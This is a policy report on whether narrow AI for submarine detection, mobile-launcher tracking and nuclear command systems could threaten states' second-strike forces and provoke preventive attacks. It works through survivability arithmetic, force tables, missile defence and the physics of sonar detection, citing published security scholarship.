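# Narrow AI threats to nuclear second-strike forces as a trigger for preventive attack

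## What is a nuclear second strike, and what could threaten it?

A nuclear second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. The ability to carry one out is the core of nuclear deterrence, which means dissuading an opponent from attacking by making the consequences too severe. A surprise attack that destroyed nine-tenths of a rival's weapons would still not be worthwhile if the remaining tenth could reach the attacker's cities. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that against a rival that could retaliate in this way, "a first strike would be suicidal".

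The size of an arsenal matters less than the part of it that would still work after a first strike. Britain and France, for example, have never tried to match Russia's number of warheads. They sized their forces only to get through Moscow's missile defences in retaliation (Gottemoeller 2021, *The Standstill Conundrum*). Survivability is the likelihood that enough weapons, and the means to order their use, outlast a first strike. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate.

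A second-strike capability also protects a state from coercion in peacetime. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington can push Moscow only so far on matters Moscow cares about, because doing so risks nuclear escalation. A state that lost its second strike would lose that protection, and its rivals could coerce it without attacking. A government might therefore run large risks to preserve its retaliatory force.

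### How nuclear forces survive

The survivability of nuclear forces has traditionally depended on hardening, concealment and redundancy, according to a review of work by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars. Hardening means protecting weapons with enough concrete and steel that only a very close hit destroys them. Concealment means keeping the attacker from knowing where to aim. Redundancy means having many weapons of different kinds, so that the attacker has to succeed against all of them at once. Lieber and Press argue that accurate warheads have made hardening less effective and that better sensors are now making concealment less effective.

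A state can also preserve its ability to retaliate by acting quickly. Under launch on warning, it fires its retaliatory missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, so the missiles need not survive the attack. However, leaders must decide within minutes, relying on their sensors. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that Russia and the United States therefore require two independent kinds of detection before they treat a warning as real. They estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China seems to be moving toward launch on warning too. The US Department of Defense believes that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a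 command centre within three to four minutes.

The main types of force lean on these supports in very different proportions.

A silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds a missile ready to fire. Silo missiles launch quickly and hit accurately, but, as Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute notes, an enemy generally knows where they are. One incoming missile with several separately aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos. AI adds little to finding targets that never move, so silos are mostly a side issue here.

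Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they survive an attack by taking off before it arrives. They are the only long-range nuclear force that leaders can recall after launch. The United States stores about 300 nuclear weapons at its bomber bases, and crews would need enough warning to load them onto the bombers and escape an attack.

A mobile launcher, or transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It survives by moving and by hiding under netting, in tunnels, beneath bridges or in Russia's taiga forests. Commanders can also communicate with it more easily than with a submerged submarine.

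A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by hiding. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern boats are so quiet that submarines have collided because neither crew heard the other. Weitz describes Chinese boats as traditionally noisier than Russian or Western ones, which gives China a reason to keep them in defended waters near home.

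Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of warning sensors, command posts and links through which leaders learn of an attack and order retaliation. If it fails, intact missiles may never receive a launch order. These systems already use some AI. Kristensen and Korda assume that its main role is in support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it stays out of targeting and launch authority. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), is more alarmed and describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command to speed up decisions. Because of secrecy, public evidence cannot settle the disagreement.

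### Which states rely on which forces

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, which do not divide Russia's land-based missiles into silo and mobile ones. *Current status*, a separate tally of Russian forces, counts 18 mobile Topol-M and 180 mobile Yars launchers. Subtracting those 198 from Kristensen and Korda's total of 324 leaves 126 in silos.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
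|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 126 in silos, 198 mobile (long-range only) | 13 SSBNs | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 400, all in silos | 14 SSBNs | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 343 in silos, 432 mobile | 6 SSBNs | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | None | 4 SSBNs | 50 fighters |
| Britain | 225 | None | 4 SSBNs | None |
| India | 190 | 88 | 3 SSBNs possibly operational | 48 |
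| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | None | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | No SSBNs; 5 diesel-electric boats that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | About 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | Number uncertain | None operational | None listed |

The same breakthrough would hurt some of these states badly and leave others almost untouched. Britain is the most vulnerable because it keeps its whole deterrent on four submarines. One is in overhaul, and usually only one is at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. An enemy that could find that submarine and hit the others in port could disarm Britain. Britain plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft for a NATO nuclear role, but they will not begin that role until the early 2030s. France's deterrent has four submarines and 50 aircraft.

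The United States has no road-mobile missile launchers because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven on their roads. A system that tracked mobile launchers perfectly would therefore seriously threaten Russian and Chinese forces but not American ones. A system that found submarines would threaten American forces, since submarines carry about 970 of the country's 1,770 deployed warheads.

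China's launcher counts can overstate the nuclear force it has ready to fire. Of its 432 mobile launchers, 300 are for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and only about a third of those have a nuclear role. China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, according to the US Defense Department's 2025 count, so many of the 343 silos may be empty. Most Chinese warheads are stored away from their missiles, and perhaps 34 are with operational forces. To use most of its warheads in a second strike, China would have to move them to their missiles after warning of an attack, unless it had already done so.

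Pakistan also keeps its warheads apart from its launchers, and it has no missile submarines. Its land-based missiles, like India's and most of North Korea's, travel on mobile launchers. For these states, an attacker's ability to track vehicles on land matters far more than its ability to find submarines.

### Where narrow AI comes in

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task, unlike general-purpose AI such as a large chatbot. A narrow AI program that threatens submarines might classify underwater sounds and pick out a faint engine from the noise of shipping and waves. One that threatens mobile launchers might search satellite images and recognise the vehicles as they move. One that threatens NC3 might look for weaknesses in the software a command network runs on. None of these programs would need to understand strategy or anything else outside its task.

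Much of the public argument is about very advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions a "transparent ocean" and the pinpointing of mobile launchers among the "superweapons" that such AI might produce. But a navy could pursue a transparent ocean with specialised software and many sensors, and a satellite agency could try to track mobile launchers in the same way. In a 2021 essay, Gottemoeller predicted that cheap, plentiful sensors and AI analysis would expose the retaliatory forces of all five established nuclear powers within 20 or 25 years, and at roughly the same time. She did not base this forecast on a model. She was also much surer about mobile missiles than about submarines. She had long doubted that submarines would become easy to find, and only the arrival of quantum sensors had made her wonder whether they might.

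Lalwani adds missile defence to the list of ways to prevent a second strike. A defence that could stop a full attack is a remote prospect, but one that could intercept a few surviving missiles would make the other methods more useful, because they would no longer have to stop every missile.

### Three dangers, and who does the attacking

People who call such a technology "destabilising" may mean any of three things, which differ in who attacks what, and when.

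A state that sees a rival building a system that will expose its submarines or launchers may attack the programme before the system works, by damaging the laboratory, the data centre or the sensor network. Such an attack could happen in peacetime, with no nuclear weapon involved on either side, and is the main subject of this report.

A state that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack may fire them early in a crisis, while it still can. Leaders already face this pressure with missiles in silos, and Gottemoeller worries that submarines and mobile missiles, once exposed, would also have to stand on high alert. The pressure does not always lead to nuclear use. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. This is limited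 evidence, though, because it is a single war and India was not trying to disarm Pakistan.

Finally, the owner of the new capability may be tempted to strike first or threaten to. Lieber and Press argue that this temptation has grown, independently of AI, because very accurate nuclear weapons would allow attacks with almost no radioactive fallout, and so with far fewer deaths than Cold War planners expected. A leader who believed this, and thought he knew where every enemy weapon was, would have to decide whether to strike first, a choice no Cold War leader faced after the mid-1960s.

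Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, draw a related distinction between war to secure the advantages of AI and war to deny them to a rival. They write about AI that can match or exceed human abilities in general, but the distinction also applies to narrow AI. The dangers should be considered separately because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, a state that adopts launch on warning has less need to bomb its rival's laboratory, since it would launch its missiles before the rival's warheads arrived, but it also makes a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war.

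A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example, since Iraq had no bomb and was not about to have one. A pre-emptive attack is made because the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike, as when Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked, but the definition depends on what the attacker believed. Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a programme, by cyber or physical means, short of open military attack. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. Bombing a rival's unfinished AI programme would be preventive, while firing missiles in a crisis for fear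 of losing them to an imminent attack would be pre-emptive, even if the rival's AI were the source of that fear.

This report tests the claim that a narrow AI capability that would expose a state's retaliatory forces may provoke that state to sabotage or bomb the programme developing it before it is finished. The threatened state must believe that the capability is coming and would leave it too little to retaliate with. It must also know where the programme is and be able to do it lasting damage. Finally, it must prefer attacking to hedging, which means restoring survivability without an attack, for example with more weapons, decoys or quieter submarines. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that powerful general-purpose AI in American hands may raise the risk of preventive action if adversaries perceive the threat as severe enough, even if a decisive advantage over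 other states is technically impossible. By the same reasoning, a state could attack a submarine-detection programme that would never have worked.

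## How complete must a disarming strike be?

To escape retaliation, an attacker must do several things at nearly the same time. It must find every enemy weapon, tell the real ones from decoys and track them until its own warheads arrive. It must hit each one, check the result and strike again where it failed. It must also finish before the enemy launches on warning, which leaves less than 30 minutes for land-based missiles flying between the United States and Russia or China. Then it must shoot down whatever survives. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

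An attacker can be good at finding, identifying, following and hitting launchers and still fail, because the errors accumulate. If each step works 99% of the time, all four succeed only 96% of the time.

### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a state has n weapons and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability p. On average n(1 − p) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is p^n. With 100 weapons and p = 0.95, five survive on average and the chance that none survives is about 0.6%. For a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker must destroy each one with a probability of about 0.999.

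The table gives the chance that no weapon survives, for forces of different sizes.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 5 weapons | 20 weapons | 100 weapons | 400 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

The last column roughly matches the size of the American silo force, which has 400 missiles spread over 450 silos, according to War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. The first column is closer to the number of missile submarines a nuclear power might have at sea on an ordinary day.

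Firing more warheads at each target raises p. If one warhead works 80% of the time, two give 96% and three give 99.2%. But extra warheads don't help against a launcher the attacker never found. An attacker that locates 95 of 100 launchers will leave at least five intact no matter how many warheads it owns. Better detection, where narrow AI might help, therefore matters more than extra firepower.

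The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they often have a common cause. Breaking one code might reveal every launcher's position at once, and one type of decoy that the attacker's software cannot recognise might protect dozens of launchers. Missiles can also share errors. Leitenberg (2026) lists bias, a systematic error in aim, among the constraints on American counterforce. Bias would push every warhead off target in the same direction.

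Shared causes greatly change the odds of destroying every launcher. If a tracking system has a 90% chance of working perfectly and a 10% chance of being completely fooled, each of 100 launchers still faces a 90% chance of destruction, and ten still survive on average. But the chance of destroying all 100 is now 90%, compared with 0.003% under the independent formula. In the other 10% of cases, all 100 survive. A single breakthrough could therefore make a disarming strike look feasible much sooner than the table implies, but if the attacker was wrong, the strike would not even partly succeed.

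### Silos and accurate warheads

Silos are the easiest targets to calculate because they don't move. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) used formulas that nuclear analysts have relied on for decades and sorted each shot at a silo into three outcomes. A warhead can hit, miss by exploding too far away, or fail because the missile or warhead malfunctions. In 1985, an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch, and a submarine-launched missile had only a 9% chance. By 2017 the figures were 74% and 80%.

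Lieber and Press's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the submarine figure at about 90%. The difference is probably due to reliability. The best modern warheads rarely miss, so most of the remaining failures are malfunctions. Lieber and Press think missiles work more than 90% of the time, not the 80% traditionally assumed.

Accuracy also makes it more useful to fire several warheads at one silo. A warhead that misses and explodes near the ground throws up dust that can destroy the warheads behind it, and the dust takes about 20 minutes to settle. Planners therefore used to gain little from a third shot. Now that few warheads miss, dust is much less of a problem.

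Lieber and Press combined these improvements in a model attack on 200 silos. Two 1985 land-based warheads per silo would have left 42 silos standing. With the best submarine missiles of 2017, the expected number of survivors rounds to zero if the attacker either adds a third warhead per silo or quickly replaces missiles that fail early in flight. Some silos could still survive. If each warhead works 90% of the time, three per silo leave an average of 0.2 silos standing and an 18% chance that at least one survives. Lieber and Press treat their results as evidence of a trend. Their model leaves out launch on warning, the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the skill of its crews.

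They also argue that accuracy could make an incomplete strike less disastrous for the attacker. They simulated two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. In one, ten 455-kiloton warheads killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. In the other, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs destroyed the same sites and caused about as many deaths as a conventional operation would, provided the sites were outside cities. An enemy whose cities are intact has some reason to hold back its surviving weapons. An attacker might count on that restraint and accept a less complete strike, although the safety of its own cities would then depend on the judgement of a government it had just attacked with nuclear weapons.

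### China as a test case

Glaser and Fetter (2016) did similar calculations for an American first strike on China. Assuming that American intelligence had found all the silos, they gave a 55% to 95% chance that none of China's roughly 20 silo-based missiles would survive, and were almost certain that no more than two would survive. The attack would have required only 10 Trident submarine missiles or 40 land-based Minutemen. The 55% to 95% range implies that each silo had a 97.1% to 99.7% chance of being destroyed.

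China has since built far more silos. If those odds still held for each of the 343 it had in January 2026, the chance of destroying them all would be between almost zero and 41%. At the same ratio, the attack would take about 170 Tridents. Many of the silos may be empty, but an attacker that could not tell which ones were empty would have to hit them all.

Glaser and Fetter thought China's mobile missiles mattered even more. An attacker that could reliably detect the 25 DF-31A launchers China then had might need only 25 weapons to destroy them if they were parked, or 100 to 300 if they were moving along roads. Glaser and Fetter expected China to keep these launchers hidden if it moved them into the field early in a crisis and could fire them from unprepared sites. But they warned that large fleets of cheap imaging satellites would make the launchers harder to hide.

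Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" throughout. China nonetheless accepted this uncertainty for decades. According to *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar Wu gave, Chinese leaders did so because they put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability and placed some trust in the nuclear taboo.

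The evidence that a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter any attacker is weak, because neither superpower had a strong reason to launch a nuclear attack on China in most of those years. When Sino-Soviet relations were at their worst, in 1969, the Soviet Union did make nuclear threats. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, takes this as proof that an attacker's doubt about escaping retaliation has to be fairly large before it deters.

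### How many survivors are too many?

In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, set the standard for "assured destruction" at killing 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. Later estimates that included the effects of fire suggested that 40 one-megaton weapons could kill a fifth of the American population. Glaser and Fetter also use a much lower threshold of ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities, because the collapse of power, transport and communications would multiply the damage.

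Even ten surviving warheads are far more than needed to deter most leaders. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper, *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019), argues that a single surviving warhead could be unacceptable.

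A leader who believes that nuclear war is about to start anyway may accept a less complete disarming strike. The choice is then between possibly suffering the enemy's full first strike and suffering retaliation from whatever is left of its force, and the leader may prefer to lose ten cities rather than fifty. Loss thought that image-recognition software would bring only marginal gains to a state planning a deliberate disarming strike, because it could never offer certainty, but that it might provide "good enough" counterforce when nuclear war seems imminent.

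### Would AI change the odds?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in their interview with 80,000 Hours, expect deterrence to hold. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying submarines, silos and mobile launchers all at once, and a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can create doubt cheaply by putting netting over roads, building decoys or driving its launchers faster, and it does not need AI as good as the attacker's to do so.

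They also stress that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A navy could practise following submarines for years, but it could not run thousands of realistic trials against an enemy that was trying to survive a nuclear attack.

However, they accept that dangerous windows could open if AI improved faster than states could adapt. A state might suddenly get much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. New sensors spread across the oceans would be easier to notice.

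Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive in practice, and he expects AI to lower the cost. By the mid-2030s, a state with a large AI lead could automate much of the design and engineering of satellites, missiles and interceptors, making them ten times cheaper. It could then build surveillance and defences faster than its rival could build missiles and decoys. His argument is mainly about general-purpose AI, which would make detection systems cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers, whatever software they used.

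Pimpale's example assumes a larger cost reduction than he forecasts. In the example, a missile costs $1 million and the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the two cost the same, although equal prices would still favour the richer state. Even a tenfold reduction is a lot to expect. He cites the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, where research and administration take up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production. Pimpale has some evidence that this is possible, such as satellite navigation sensors that sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

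The two sides also imagine the attack at different times. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly discuss an enemy that is actively hiding its forces. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version, because most weapons would then be in known places and the attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. With five submarines to find, a 90% chance of getting them all requires a p of only 0.98. Pimpale assumes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, but Glaser and Fetter describe keeping some of them in the field as standard Russian practice, so Pimpale's scenario fits China better.

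A peacetime attack is also the hardest to justify. A leader who is not expecting war can avoid losing any cities by doing nothing. In a crisis the motive to strike is stronger, but by then the enemy has had time to hide its launchers and send more submarines to sea. An attacker is therefore unlikely to have a good opportunity and a strong motive at the same time.

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two, giving low odds to a disarming strike on its own and better odds to one backed by missile defence. It argues that China could probably protect itself because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has many warheads but little AI, so its arsenal would mainly buy time, and the smaller nuclear powers would be easier still to disarm. The disagreement is about how quickly the weaker side can respond. Pimpale estimates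 that an attacker with a sufficient lead would take two to five years to build what it needed. Decoys and netting would take the defender far less time, but new submarines would probably take longer.

### What missile defence adds

Missile defence lets the attacker miss a few weapons. If it stops each surviving missile with probability d, the chance that any one enemy weapon gets through is (1 − p)(1 − d). Against the same 100 launchers, each with a single-warhead missile, an attacker whose defence stops nine missiles in ten needs a p of about 0.99, rather than 0.999, for a 90% chance that nothing lands. At that p, the strike leaves an average of one launcher intact, compared with the tenth of a launcher allowed without missile defence.

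According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. They could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. But if only five missiles survived, each with one warhead and no decoys, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each missile and have about a 99% chance of stopping them all, assuming the interceptors failed independently. If each missile also carried ten convincing decoys, the 44 interceptors would face 55 objects, leaving fewer than one for each object.

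Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in 2025, aims to go much further and includes plans for interceptors in orbit. It is still unfinished, and in June 2026 Pimpale described the United States as pursuing it. The administration estimated that construction would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. An interceptor in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But the interceptors circle the Earth, so only a few are within reach of any launch site at a given moment. The essay estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and that missiles that accelerate faster would require many more.

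Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors. A rough calculation suggests that they could handle about 60 missiles launched together from the same area. That might be enough to stop what remained of a badly damaged force, but an intact force could launch more at once. Cost is another obstacle. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly would not stop Russia's. A state could also bypass the defence with nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

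A rival would see a project of this size years before it worked, and could use that time to build more missiles or sabotage the system.

### The attacker's confidence and the defender's fear

Suppose a first strike has a 10% chance of destroying a state's entire retaliatory force. Hardly any government would accept the 90% chance of nuclear retaliation unless it thought war was already coming. But the defender may not be willing to rely on the enemy's caution when a strike would have a 10% chance of destroying its deterrent.

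The two governments will also estimate the odds of a successful strike differently. The attacker worries that it has mistaken decoys for real launchers or failed to find some tunnels, while the defender worries about sensors it doesn't know exist. Lieber and Press point out that a force that depends on hiding can become exposed almost overnight, and that its owner may not find out. A cautious attacker might therefore put the chance of success at 10% while a cautious defender puts it at 40%.

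China's behaviour suggests that a state's tolerance for this risk can change. For decades it accepted a force that might not have survived an attack. The US government now expects it to have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. One obvious possible reason is fear of a disarming strike. On Glaser and Fetter's lower estimate, an American president who attacked in 2016 would have faced a 45% chance that at least one Chinese silo missile survived, but that still left Chinese leaders with a 55% chance of losing them all.

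## Can AI find ballistic missile submarines at sea?

An attacker can map a missile silo years in advance, but it has to find a submarine again on each patrol. Submarines at sea make up most of the nuclear forces that the United States, Britain and France would have left after a surprise attack. Strategic anti-submarine warfare means finding, following and threatening these submarines. Ocean transparency is a hypothetical condition in which a navy could reliably locate submarines across large areas of sea.

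To hunt a submarine, a navy has to detect a signal, classify it as a submarine rather than a whale or a trawler, fix its position, follow it and be ready to attack. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, helps most with classification. But its ability to expose a missile submarine depends more on detection and following, which are limited by the physics of the sea and the number of sensors.

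### Detecting a quiet submarine

Submarine hunters depend mainly on passive sonar, which listens and makes no sound of its own. Whether it picks up a submarine comes down to a sum in decibels (dB), a scale on which every extra 10 dB means ten times the power:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

At a signal excess of zero, the sonar has about an even chance of reporting the submarine.

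| Term | Meaning | What machine learning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | How loud the submarine is, measured at one metre | Nothing |
| Transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar | Nothing to the loss itself, but better ocean models can show where to put sensors |
| Noise level | Background sound from ships, waves and animals | Recognise some noise sources and subtract them |
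| Array gain | What a row of underwater microphones (hydrophones) gains by listening in one direction | Combine the hydrophones better, within limits that the array's length sets |
| Detection threshold | How far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports it | Work with a weaker signal, which is the main opening for AI |

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) quotes a source level of 120 dB for China's Type 094 missile submarine, from a Chinese source of the early 2000s. This example uses round numbers for the other terms, with 70 dB of noise, 20 dB of array gain and a threshold of 10 dB. The sound can then lose 60 dB on its way to the sonar and still give it an even chance of detecting the submarine. If sound spreads equally in all directions, the loss is 20 log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres, so the sonar's range is 1,000 metres.

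If better software lowers the detection threshold by 6 dB, the sound can lose 66 dB and still be detected. The detection range doubles to 2,000 metres, and the area that one sonar covers quadruples. That is a large improvement to expect from software. To get the same gain by older means, a navy would need roughly four times as many hydrophones, or would have to listen about 16 times as long while the sea and the submarine kept changing.

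Quieting has reduced submarines' detectability by far more than 6 dB. Western submarines cut theirs "by some orders of magnitude" during the Cold War, according to *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, Australian National University, 2020). Two orders of magnitude would be 20 dB, which would cut the detection range to a tenth and the area covered to a hundredth. A 6 dB gain would then restore the range to only a fifth of its original value.

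Natural variation in the sea is also larger than the gains software is likely to deliver. Stefanick, a Brookings researcher who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, collects measurements from the waters where Chinese and Russian missile submarines patrol. Off Hainan, where China bases its boats, transmission loss can change by 20 to 30 dB with a small change of direction. Noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, noise has recently risen by about 10 dB a decade as shipping has grown, a rate that would cancel a 6 dB improvement in detection in about six years. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study in the Texas National Security Review, found that warming water is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

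In shallow water the surface and the seabed confine sound, so in principle it can weaken more slowly than sound that spreads equally in all directions, and 6 dB can more than double the range. But the seabed also absorbs and scatters sound, so ranges in shallow water are usually shorter in practice.

A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American sensors could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. A large seabed array would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, and a sonar towed behind a ship would detect one at 1 to 6 kilometres. Covering the strait might therefore take anywhere from 2 to 25 seabed arrays.

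### Telling a submarine from everything else

A sonar that reports every faint sound produces too many false alarms to be useful. A network of 1,000 sensors that each check for a submarine once a second would make 86.4 million checks a day. If one check in a million gave a false alarm, the network would report about 86 false contacts a day. If an aircraft or ship needed six hours to investigate each one, about 22 aircraft or ships would have to work around the clock.

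The navy could set a stricter detection threshold. One false alarm in a billion decisions would mean one false contact every 12 days, and in purely random noise the change would reduce sensitivity by only a decibel or two. But many false contacts come from ships, whales and decoys, which can be louder than a submarine, and a stricter threshold does not remove them. The system has to identify them, and machine learning is good at this.

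In July 2026, the US Navy tested a Lockheed Martin AI program called SensorMAX during the Rim of the Pacific exercise near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, and SensorMAX helped the crews identify targets (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Lockheed says that a crew could manage eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before, and that operators could retrain the program on a new sound in under five minutes. These improvements in workload and speed do not show that sonobuoys can now detect quieter submarines or detect submarines from farther away.

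Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but struggle to sort the data. He is probably right about submarines whose sound already reaches the sensors, because a tired analyst can miss a faint tone that software would catch. But better sorting will not recover a tone that is too weak to separate from the noise. Published neural-network detectors still get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, according to Stefanick, who knows of no comprehensive study of how well they work as sea conditions change.

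The software also needs training examples. A navy can record merchant ships every day, but it may have very few recordings of a rival's newest missile submarine moving slowly at depth. The rival can play its own recordings through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. In shallow water, the high frequencies that would reveal a decoy fade with distance. Generative AI could produce more varied fakes, but Stefanick expects only a modest improvement because simple recordings already work.

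### Keeping hold of it

A submarine that escapes tracking quickly becomes hard to find again. At 5 knots, it could be anywhere within 222 kilometres of its last known position after a day, a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England. After two days, the circle is four times as big.

Stefanick assumes that an attack submarine, which navies use to hunt ships and other submarines, detects everything within 10 kilometres and searches at 10 kilometres per hour. It therefore sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. After one day, the circle around the lost submarine is growing by almost 13,000 square kilometres an hour, so it would take about 65 attack submarines just to match its growth.

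Finding a submarine without earlier contact takes months. If searchers sweep an area C each hour within a patrol zone of area A, their chance of finding a moving submarine within t hours is roughly 1 − e^(−Ct/A). This chance never reaches 100%, because the submarine may move into water they have already searched.

Stefanick applies this to ten American attack submarines looking for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. His assumptions favour the searchers, who know which 600,000-square-kilometre zone each boat is in, never have a false alarm and face no interference. Even so, they need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any given boat. The chance that they have found all five is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days.

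If AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, these times would halve. Reaching a 90% chance of finding all five boats would still take about four months, and the hunters would have to keep tracking each boat they found until they had found the last one.

The alternative is to start following each submarine as it leaves port, as American boats did with Soviet ones in the Cold War. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but does not reliably give its distance. The follower has to keep manoeuvring to work out where its target is, so it must be faster than the target while staying quiet. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the acoustic advantage it had over the Soviet navy. Better software can estimate the target's position from fewer bearings, but it cannot make the following submarine quieter.

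After finding a submarine, an attacker would have to hit it before it moved too far. If a weapon took 30 minutes to arrive, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be 4.6 kilometres from its last known position. Sinking one submarine would also warn the others.

### Other ways to look

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the sound has to travel both ways, so a 6 dB gain raises the range by only about 40%. The submarine's crew can also hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives them a chance to avoid the hunter. In the Yellow Sea, a typical range for one kind of active sonar is 3.5 to 5 kilometres.

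Multistatic sonar partly avoids this problem by placing silent receivers well away from the transmitter. AI can help combine the receivers' data and distinguish a submarine's echo from echoes off the seabed. A navy can run such a system in its own waters, where it has no need to hide, but far from home the transmitters would be easy to locate and attack.

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance. Ordinary magnetic sensors detect it at about one kilometre. Some advocates of quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through the behaviour of atoms, claim these can detect it at 6 kilometres. At that distance the signal is 216 times weaker than at one kilometre, while the natural magnetic noise is just as strong. AI can subtract some of the noise, but a sensor this sensitive is also easier to fool with a decoy.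 *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, reports that Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetometer on a drone, but adds that the method would require a huge network of sensors even in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea.

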